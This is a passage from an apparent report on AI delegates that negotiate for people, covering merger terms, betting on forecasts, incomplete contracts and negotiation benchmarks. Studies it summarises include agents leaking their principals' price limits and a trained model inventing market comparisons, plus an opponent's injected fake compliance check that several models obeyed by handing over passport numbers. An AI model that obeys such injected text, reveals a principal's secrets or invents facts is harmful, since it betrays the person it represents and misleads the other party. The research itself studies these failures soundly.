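Critch and Russell add that such contracts help only if the principals still uphold them after the bets are settled. Under an ordinary contract, Ana might refuse to continue after losing her bet. A merger takes that choice away, which is a serious problem for whichever side forecasts badly.

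### Gains judged in advance and afterwards

Ana's expected gain from the merger was about 70.6 over the disagreement point, but she ends up 9 units below it. Anyone who says that a delegate must leave its principal better off has to decide whether to judge by the expected gain or the actual result.

Courts judge a trustee's investment decision by the circumstances when it was made. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance*, a section of the state's trust law, a court considers the trustee's conduct and the facts at the time, not hindsight or the return. Doing worse than a market index is not evidence of a breach. Under the same rule, Ana's delegate would not be at fault for bad luck, such as the unexpected rise in crop prices, but would still be at fault for a reckless bet that succeeded.

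But the expected gain depends on whose forecast one uses. By Ben's forecast, the merger gives Ana an average of only

0.1 × 99.4 + 0.9 × 11.0 ≈ 19.9,

slightly less than no merger at all. The two delegates agree that the deal is good for both principals only because they disagree about the bridge.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious. He argues that a unanimous preference settles the matter only if people also share their reasons for it, although people normally treat unanimity as enough. The agreement can be spurious even when each side reasons perfectly well from its own probabilities.

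Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turned the idea into a test. Suppose Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel a year from now, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third. They bet their dollars on it, and each expects to end up with $1.33. The bet fails the test because there are only two dollars to share, so no single probability could make it good for both.

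In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She is 90 percent sure of success but will not risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at only 30 percent, and agrees to provide the $1 million in return for half the profit. Barry expects to gain

0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8

million dollars. They disagree about the odds too, but their deal doesn't depend on it, since both would still want it if Barry shared Agnes's belief. So Gilboa and colleagues count a deal as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and there is some single belief under which everyone would still prefer it.

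The result of this test depends on what the merger is compared with. Under the shifting weights, Ana and Ben both do better than with no merger if the chance of the bridge opening on time is between about 10 and 67 percent, so the merger as a whole passes. But the shifting weights fail when compared with the same merger at fixed equal weights. They give Ana and Ben a total of about 110.4 whatever happens, and fixed weights give them 141.4, so no shared belief could make both prefer the shift. The surplus from joining the farms is large enough for the whole merger to pass despite a bad bet, so a careful delegate would apply the test to each important term, not just to the whole package.

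The test also has a loophole, which Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. The shared belief can be any belief, including one that neither side holds. Two delegates could pass by adding a far-fetched possibility in which the deal makes both principals rich, then citing a belief that makes it likely. To prevent this, the delegates would first have to agree on a sensible list of things that might happen.

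Delegates that run on the same model can have a related problem. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), people who share a range of possible probabilities can still reach a superficial agreement, because each relies on a different probability within it.

### How much to stake on a forecast

Ana's delegate makes the forecast about the bridge and decides to bet on it. If Ana were sure of her own forecast, she could bet on it herself, as people bet on elections and horse races, and nobody would have to protect her from doing so. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money. They would be troubled by a pension fund that offered its members half the market's return and justified this by its own unusually optimistic forecast.

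The bet on the bridge helps Ana only if the chance of an on-time opening is above about 68 percent. Her delegate puts it at 90 percent, but Ben's delegate, which may be just as capable, puts it at 10, and the average is 50. A diligent delegate would want to know why they disagree before staking her influence on the answer. Critch and Russell's result assumes that the two sides know each other's beliefs and have already adjusted their own as far as they wish to. Critch considers this unrealistic when one side has seen evidence that the other hasn't. In that case, Ana's delegate might do better to get the evidence, perhaps in exchange for a slightly lower weight, than to bet against it. Critch also warns that either side may gain by misreporting its beliefs.

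Ana's attitude to risk also matters, but her utility figures already include it if they are accurate. In the cake example, a more cautious Alice might value half a cake at 28 instead of 20 and would then turn down a bet worth 27. A delegate that counted cake, dollars or acres instead of utility would accept bets that its principal would refuse.

A cautious principal can still gain from terms that depend on future events. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper on deals made before a period of very rapid AI progress, describes two people who will each have either 100 units of resources or 10, with equal chances. Annie cares only about her average. Bob is cautious and values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 31.6 units. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if times are good, and Annie agrees to give Bob 8 if they are bad. Bob's position is then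 worth a guaranteed 35.5 units to him, and Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. They agree about the odds, so the deal is insurance and not a bet. Ana's delegate could reasonably make her weight depend on future events too, so that it rises in years when her own farm does badly.

### Decisions that the terms leave open

Most contracts leave some future decisions open. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked who gets to make them. They distinguished specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to the owner. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, the book sells well, and the publisher wants another print run that the contract does not mention. Whoever owns the press can decide whether to print it. The extra run will probably go ahead whoever owns the press, since both sides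 can gain from it, but a printer who owns the press can hold out for more of the profit.

A joint agent can still have this problem. Its instruction to maximize a weighted sum applies to every decision, but the agent still needs information about what Ana wants. Suppose an energy company offers to cover both farms with solar panels, and nobody has ever asked Ana how she would feel about giving up farming. Someone has to enter or correct the figures that represent her wishes. If only Ben can update the agent or switch it off, he is in the same position as the printer and can ask for something in return before he approves a correction she needs. Ana could then lose later surplus even if her weight looked fair when the delegates agreed on it.

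Fear of this can also lead parties to waste part of the surplus. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant next to a coal mine. Years into their contract, the plant needs coal with less ash. The contract does not require the mine to supply it, so the mine can charge heavily for it. A plant that expects this may locate between several mines instead, even if transport costs more. Ana might likewise keep her own machinery and customers in case the merger goes badly, even though sharing would be cheaper.

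Giving one side all the control does not solve the problem. If the power plant buys the mine, it can order the coal it wants, but the mine's manager has less reason to look for improvements, since the new owner can block them or take part of the gain. Hart reports that investors in start-ups often arrange to take more control if the company does badly. Ana's delegate could ask for something similar, such as the right for Ana to block major changes whenever her utility falls below an agreed level.

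The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected to this theory, arguing that a clever enough contract can make ownership unnecessary. In one version, the mine's manager reports the cost of supplying better coal, and the power plant may challenge the report. If it does, a test offer shows who was right, and the side that was wrong pays a large fine. Hart knew of no real contracts that work this way, and concluded that people are not fully rational. Capable AI delegates might be able to make such a contract work, and control would then matter less to Ana. But they would have to design the procedure before they shut down.

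### Terms that protect a principal

A guaranteed minimum for one party often takes little from the other. After the missed forecast, raising Ana from 11 to 20 would take about 1.4 of Ben's 99.4 units. After the new crop, bringing her back to 20 would take just over 1 of his 393. Higher guarantees take more, and keeping her at 60 after the new crop would take 73 from him. No term can guarantee her 20 if a drought leaves the farms unable to produce that much.

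The delegates could also limit how far the weights shift. The table shows what each principal gets from the bet on the bridge under three rules.

| Rule for the weights | Average each side expects | Average if the true chance is 50% | Result for the side that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 90.6 | 55.2 | 11.0 |
| Always between 0.3 and 0.7 | 86.7 | 65.7 | 39.4 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

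The middle rule lowers what each side expects by about 4 units and leaves the loser about 28 units better off. Fixed weights appear to give up a lot in the first column, but they are best for both principals if neither forecast is any good. A delegate unsure of its forecasts therefore has good reason to accept a limit.

Scheduled renegotiation deals with changes that nobody foresaw. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica would turn out to be. Forethought points out that the new terms will favor whichever side is stronger by then, and that each side may spend the years before the review strengthening its bargaining position. Frequent reviews also bring back the problem of the coal mine, because a side that has come to depend on the other can expect worse terms at the next review.

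Renegotiation also requires someone to bargain for Ana. The Texas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2003) requires a trustee who delegates investment work to take care in choosing the agent and setting the terms, and to review the agent's work periodically. A delegate that merges and shuts down cannot carry out that review. Ana's delegate could arrange for a small separate advocate to survive the merger, with a right to inspect the joint agent and report to her. An advocate that could only report would add little overhead. Letting it block decisions as well would protect her better but would revive some of the disputes the merger was supposed to end.

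Finally, the delegates could merge only some activities. Ana and Ben might share water and machinery but keep their land and crops separate. They would lose the gains from planning the two farms together, but a bad weight or a bad forecast would do less damage, and each would still have a working farm to go back to.

### When a binding merger protects the weaker side

All these terms guard Ana against the dangers of a permanent merger, but permanence may also be her best protection. Suppose Ben's farm grows richer every year and he can afford ever better delegates. If they bargained afresh each spring, Ana would probably get less each time, and Ben could threaten to divert the stream before every round. A joint agent that gives her a weight of 0.43 would keep that weight however strong Ben became. Ana would then need a good negotiator only once, which a weak principal may find easier to arrange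 than one every year.

This reply is strong if Ben cannot alter the joint agent and the initial terms are good. The second condition matters because the agent will keep to a weight of 0.23 as reliably as to a better one. That reliability makes the first bargain more important and gives a diligent delegate more reason to work hard on it.

Forethought makes a similar case for early agreements between great powers. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of winning total dominance through AI. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side values every tenfold increase equally, so it values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000. Once one side is 99 percent likely to win, it will accept no less than about 91 percent of the total.

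Waiting reduces the expected surplus even if nobody knows which side the news will favor. Forethought measures the surplus as 10,000 units minus the guaranteed amounts the two sides would accept instead of the gamble. It is 9,800 at even odds but falls to about 6,016 if news moves the odds to 90 percent for either side. If the two sides always divided the surplus in the same proportions, the weaker would gain most from dealing early and the stronger might prefer to wait, so the weaker may have to offer a larger share to get an early deal. Ana's delegate might reasonably accept a somewhat smaller share now if it had good evidence that she would be much weaker later.

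The main argument against early agreements is that people may sign before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and unfamiliar with shares, so they soon sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Early agreements are also hard to enforce, because a great power that is about to win everything has little reason to keep its promise. Forethought is unsure whether monitoring by AI, or a jointly built enforcer, could hold it to the deal.

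Forethought tentatively favors allowing some early agreements, with safeguards. One safeguard would limit how much of their future resources people can commit, for example to 10 percent. Another would cancel a deal if a later AI model, chosen in advance, finds that the deal was ill-conceived when the parties made it. A deal that merely turned out badly would stand. In a merger, such a clause could release Ana if her delegate had staked most of her weight on an unchecked forecast about a bridge, but not if the delegate had bought sensible insurance that she turned out not to need.

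## How much of the surplus human and AI delegates obtain

Estate agents sometimes sell their own houses, and those sales show what they can achieve when they keep the proceeds. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared these sales with sales for clients, using nearly 100,000 transactions around Chicago. The agents' own houses sold for about 3.7 percent more than comparable clients' houses and stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer. The gap was wider where agents knew much more than their clients about what a house was worth.

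Levitt and Syverson blame the commission. An agent who personally keeps 1.5 percent of the price earns only $150 from an extra $10,000, which hardly justifies another week of viewings, so the agent has a reason to persuade the client to accept a decent early offer. Most clients who accepted such offers presumably preferred selling to keeping the house, but they got less than their agents would have held out for if the house had been their own.

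An AI delegate earns no commission and loses nothing by waiting, so it doesn't have those reasons to settle early. In tests, AI delegates have still often accepted a small share of the surplus.

### Keeping to the limit and losing the surplus

SovereignNegotiation-Bench, Liu's set of tests based on the duties of agents, contains 1,764 scenarios in which an AI agent negotiates for a simulated person over things like refunds, medical bills and used goods. The person sets two thresholds. The agent may accept any offer above the higher threshold, must ask before accepting one between the two, and may never accept one below the lower threshold, which is the person's reservation value.

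The other side is a script, so every agent faces the same opponent. After each refusal, the script concedes a fixed fraction of the gap between its last offer and the most it can give. It can give more if the agent produces useful evidence, such as a receipt, or takes the matter to a higher level. But if the agent reveals its own limit, the script offers exactly that and makes no further concessions.

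Liu scores surplus as

(*v* − *r*) / (*v*\* − *r*),

where *v* is the value of the deal to the principal, *r* the reservation value, and *v*\* the best value an agent could reach without breaching a duty. A deal at the limit scores 0, and so does a failure to agree. The table shows results for four simple programs that follow fixed rules and for two language models.

| Agent | Scenarios that end in a deal | Deals below the limit (share of scenarios) | Average surplus score |
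|---|---|---|---|
| Program that accepts the first offer | 100% | 99% | −1.48 |
| Careful program | 82% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Careful program that reveals its limit | 60% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Program that never concedes | 3% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (Google) | 82% | 1% | 0.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 53% | 3% | 0.12 |

The loyalty check, in the third column, flags only the program that accepts the first offer. The talkative program differs from the careful one only by a sentence that states the principal's limit, and that sentence eliminates the whole surplus. Liu's benchmark penalizes this as a breach of confidentiality, not of loyalty. The loyalty check also does not flag the program that never concedes, although the other side walked out in 97 percent of scenarios. That program is an extreme case of the tough delegate that leaves its principal at the disagreement point.

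Gemma-4-26B-A4B did best of the 17 language models. It closed as many deals as the careful program and almost never went below the limit, yet it scored less than half as much, so most of the difference must lie in the terms. The comparison slightly favors the program, because Liu wrote it knowing something about how the scenarios were generated. But the program only presented evidence, kept quiet about the limit, and escalated when told that an offer was final. When an institution claimed that there was nobody else to appeal to, which was never true, the models escalated in only 56 percent of cases.

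All but one of the models also revealed the limit more often than they broke it, and the worst revealed it in 80 percent of its negotiations. In one case, Gemma-4-26B-A4B asked an internet provider for a $165 credit, said in the same sentence that $145 or more would avoid a formal complaint, and got $145.

To measure how much surplus a model loses by making such remarks, Liu added a sentence revealing the model's limit to the first message sent by each of two smaller models. Where a model reached a deal both with and without the added sentence, and had not revealed the limit on its own, the sentence lowered its surplus score by about 0.3. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the scripted opponent exploits a known limit perfectly and opponents run by language models often fail to do so.

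A gain for the principal was also poor evidence that the agent had behaved well. Of the agreements the models reached, 48 percent involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality, and 29 percent of those still left the principal with a positive surplus.

### Diligent bargaining for almost nothing

Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench directly measures the principal's share of the surplus. In its marketplace task, an AI agent buys one product for a user who has a private maximum price, from a seller with a private minimum. The seller always opens above the user's maximum, so the agent has to bargain, and it has ten rounds. In a second task, the agent arranges a meeting for a user who prefers some times to others. Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, always with Gemini 3 Flash on the other side.

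Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but in the marketplace all four models scored at or near zero, meaning their users paid almost as much as they were willing to pay.

In 95 percent of marketplace tasks, GPT-4.1 did badly on both this score and Microsoft's separate score for diligence, a combination Microsoft calls negligent. The other three models bargained diligently but got a poor price in roughly 90 percent of tasks, which Microsoft attributes to a lack of ability.

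If that is right, a duty of diligence may do little to protect a principal whose delegate isn't good at bargaining. But the test for diligence was lenient, because an agent passed if at least half of its choices matched those of a reasonable agent. An agent could pass by making sensible counteroffers for several rounds, even if it conceded everything in the last one. The duty of care for human agents also requires competence, and few courts would excuse a professional negotiator who followed a reasonable process but lost nine times out of ten. A diligence duty that included competence would be harder to satisfy.

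Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best possible outcome helped somewhat. It raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 in the marketplace and 0.21 in scheduling, but made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's. All four models were better at scheduling than at buying. Gemini 3 Flash combined a good process with a good result in 90 percent of the scheduling tasks, so its trouble in the marketplace did not come from a general inability to act for someone.

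The same model can get almost nothing in one version of a task and most of the surplus in another. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same marketplace task, and GPT-4.1 captured about 80 percent of the surplus in that version. The later GPT-5.5 captured 98.5 percent. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a delegate's share depends on the opponent and the procedure as well as the delegate's skill. Anyone who wanted to judge Ana's delegate by a minimum share would first have to know what other delegates get from Ben under the same rules.

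### What principals notice

That kind of comparison is rarely possible outside a laboratory, since a house or a farm is sold only once. Anthropic made it possible in Project Deal by running four copies of the market at the same time, with the same 69 people and the same belongings. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. The 186 deals that people carried out came from one of the all-Opus markets.

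Across all four markets, a seller represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average for the same item than one represented by Haiku, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizable, since the median price was $12. For example, the same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic notes that the price effects may be overstated if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

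Haiku's principals mostly did not notice that they had got worse prices. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, but any such preference was weak compared with the difference in prices.

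This is a problem for a company that offers its users' satisfaction as proof of loyal service. A principal usually knows roughly what an item is worth to her, so she can tell whether a deal beats her reservation value. She does not know what the other side would have accepted or what a better delegate would have obtained. Her satisfaction therefore indicates that she gained from the deal, which is much the same thing the sufficiency view tests for, but it indicates little about the size of her share. Keppel and Knatchbull were both content with their prices until they found out what their agents had not told them. If Ana said she was delighted with 28, that would show only that she prefers 28 to 20.

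AI delegates allow a better check, because someone can run the same negotiation again with a different delegate. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude about their reading for about five minutes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. The researchers then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Ana's provider could rerun the merger talks with several delegates to see whether 28 was typical. It would need a faithful copy of Ben's delegate, which Ben may not want to hand over because the reruns would reveal how far he could be pushed.

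The reruns in Project Swap showed that an agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did. Project Deal had produced similar evidence. Items from sellers who told their agents to bargain hard sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference arose because these sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on what sellers received. They also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

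The agents followed instructions well. One participant asked for the manner of an exasperated cowboy, and the agent used it in every message. So a principal with a weak delegate probably can't make up for it by telling the delegate to bargain harder. The choice of model matters more, and the company that supplies the delegate usually makes that choice. This is a reason to place a duty to bargain competently on the company, instead of leaving principals to write better instructions.

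### Offers that others refuse

An agent that wants more for its principal has to make some offers that the other side will reject. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this costs. In its bargaining game, three players start with ten chips of each color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player privately values chips of the other colors at between 10 cents and $1. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, they can share a gain of 70 cents by swapping it for a green one. The players take turns proposing swaps, with nine proposals in all.

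The researchers had 216 people play in groups of three for real money, then gave the same starting positions to groups of AI agents. Some groups consisted of language models (GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro) and others of Bayesian agents, which are programs that estimate how much the other players value each color and revise the estimates after every acceptance or refusal. On its turn, a Bayesian agent proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself, given the chance that someone will accept.

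The groups of Bayesian agents made the most selfish proposals and were often refused, but they still achieved 74 to 80 percent of the largest total gain possible without making any player worse off. In the version with three colors, people achieved 59 percent and language models up to 62 percent. The language models reached their result by making modest offers that left a lot for the others, who usually accepted. People's offers looked fairer than the language models' but were refused more often.

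The greediest players created the largest total, even though tough bargaining can easily end in no deal. This is probably because refusals did little harm in this game. A refused proposal used up one turn, nobody could walk away, and the Bayesian agents learned something about the other players' values from the refusal. Liu's program that never concedes was also refused often, but it learned nothing from the refusals, and its opponent could leave.

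Ana's delegate would have to work out which of these situations it was in. If Ben's delegate will keep talking after it refuses an offer, a delegate whose offers are never refused is probably asking for too little.

Each group in the study contained only one kind of player, and the percentages measure the whole group's gain. When all players are equally generous, their generosity doesn't necessarily leave any of them worse off on average. A single generous language model in a group of Bayesian agents might do much worse, but Qian and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

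### Training delegates to bargain

Hua and colleagues attribute the weakness of AI delegates to the way companies train them. A general assistant learns to be open, agreeable and eager for consensus, and those habits put it at a disadvantage in a negotiation. They trained a small language model, with about 4 billion parameters, on six bargaining tasks by trial and error, using a reward that depended only on the result for its principal. For the two price-bargaining tasks, the model first learned from examples of good bargaining.

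In the marketplace task, training raised the model's share of the surplus from 17 to 84 percent. Before training, its first offer averaged 96 percent of the most its user would pay, and 62 percent of its opening messages revealed the user's limit or budget. After training, its first offer averaged 36 percent, and it almost never revealed the limit. In a similar task based on Craigslist advertisements, the untrained model had a target of $209 for an item listed at $275. It opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained model offered $150, then $165, rejected $250, and bought at $190.

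After learning from examples, the Craigslist buyer mentioned market prices or comparable items in nearly 30 percent of its messages, up from 4 percent. It had no information about other prices, so it made up some of these comparisons. Hua and colleagues list this as a limitation, but we should expect it when the reward counts only the buyer's share of the surplus. A law that judged delegates only by their principals' share would encourage companies to train them the same way.

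When the parties bargain only over price, such training also cannot give every principal a larger share of the same surplus. In the marketplace, the buyer's and seller's shares add up to 100 percent, so when GPT-5.5 gets 98.5 percent for the buyer, the seller keeps 1.5 percent. If every buyer and seller had a delegate trained like this, the average share could not exceed 50 percent, and it would be lower if more of the talks failed. Training can still keep Ana from being the only one with a weak delegate.

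For three of the tasks, where the parties bargain over several things at once, Hua and colleagues built an idea of fairness into the reward. When two players divide a set of objects, for example, they first find the best result a player can get from a division that wastes nothing and leaves neither player preferring the other's share. The reward rises most steeply around that point. If the fair result is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, an improvement from 0.5 to 0.7 adds about 0.29 to the reward, while an improvement from 0.8 to 1 adds about 0.18. The model has the strongest incentive to reach its fair share, though it still gets more reward for exceeding it. In terms of the three duties, this reward is a softened version of the largest-share duty, centered on a fair-share rule.

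Training can also target disclosure. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define loyalty as control over information, meaning that an agent withholds facts the other side could exploit and does not let manipulative messages sway its decisions. They trained three small models against an opponent that tried to reconstruct the principal's private facts from each reply. The models' leakage scores, which give more weight to more damaging facts, fell by 31 to 44 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 37 to under 6 percent. The models' scores for advancing the principal's task also rose by about 5 to 11 points.

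Two much larger models without this training scored 11 percent (Claude Opus 4.8) and 19 percent (GPT-5.5) for leakage. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints.

Training models to be more discreet did not make them lie more either. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1 percent, with similar rates before and after training. Guarding a principal's secrets therefore does not seem to require lying, and the invented prices in the Craigslist task seem to come from the particular training used there. But Huang and colleagues did not measure how the surplus was divided. Liu's experiment on revealing the limit gives good reason to expect that the more discreet models would also get better terms, though no one has tested that directly.

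### From small trades to a merger

Most of this evidence comes from simulated refunds and purchases, and the deals that people carried out involved things like a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Stronger models have since replaced those tested and may well bargain better, but the improvement has not been steady. In Hua and colleagues' marketplace task, GPT-4.1 captured 80 percent of the surplus, GPT-5.1 77 percent, GPT-5.2 73 percent and GPT-5.5 98.5 percent. A delegate's general ability therefore does not reliably predict the terms it will get.

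The other side would also have more reason to cheat in a bargain over permanent control of two farms than in one over a bicycle, because the stakes are higher. When the scripted opponent in Liu's tests put an instruction in its message, such as a fake compliance check that demanded a passport number, the models obeyed in 5 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the model. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 changed its financial recommendations after it read fabricated endorsements.

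None of these studies tests a merger. A buyer's delegate can do well knowing only the most its principal would pay, but delegates that design a joint agent need a detailed account of what each principal values. In Project Swap, after a five-minute chat, agents could predict which of two books their principal would prefer 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they traded badly. Such a mistake would be more serious in a merger than in a book swap, because the joint agent would go on acting on it for years, however well the delegate had bargained over the weights.

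Secrecy also works differently here than in a price negotiation, where a buyer almost never gains by revealing the most it would pay. If Ana's delegate refuses to tell Ben's what she cares about, the delegates cannot find the arrangements that help her a lot and hurt Ben only a little. A delegate trained only to keep secrets could protect Ana's share of the surplus but make the surplus itself smaller.

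The closest thing to a merger in these tests is a simulated job negotiation, in which a worker and a recruiter settle salary, holidays, position, workplace and company together. Both can gain by giving way on what matters less to them. Hua and colleagues' small model scored 0.48 on this task before any training and 0.59 after training on it. Training the model instead to haggle over prices in the marketplace, where it then captured 84 percent of the surplus, lowered its job negotiation score to 0.37.
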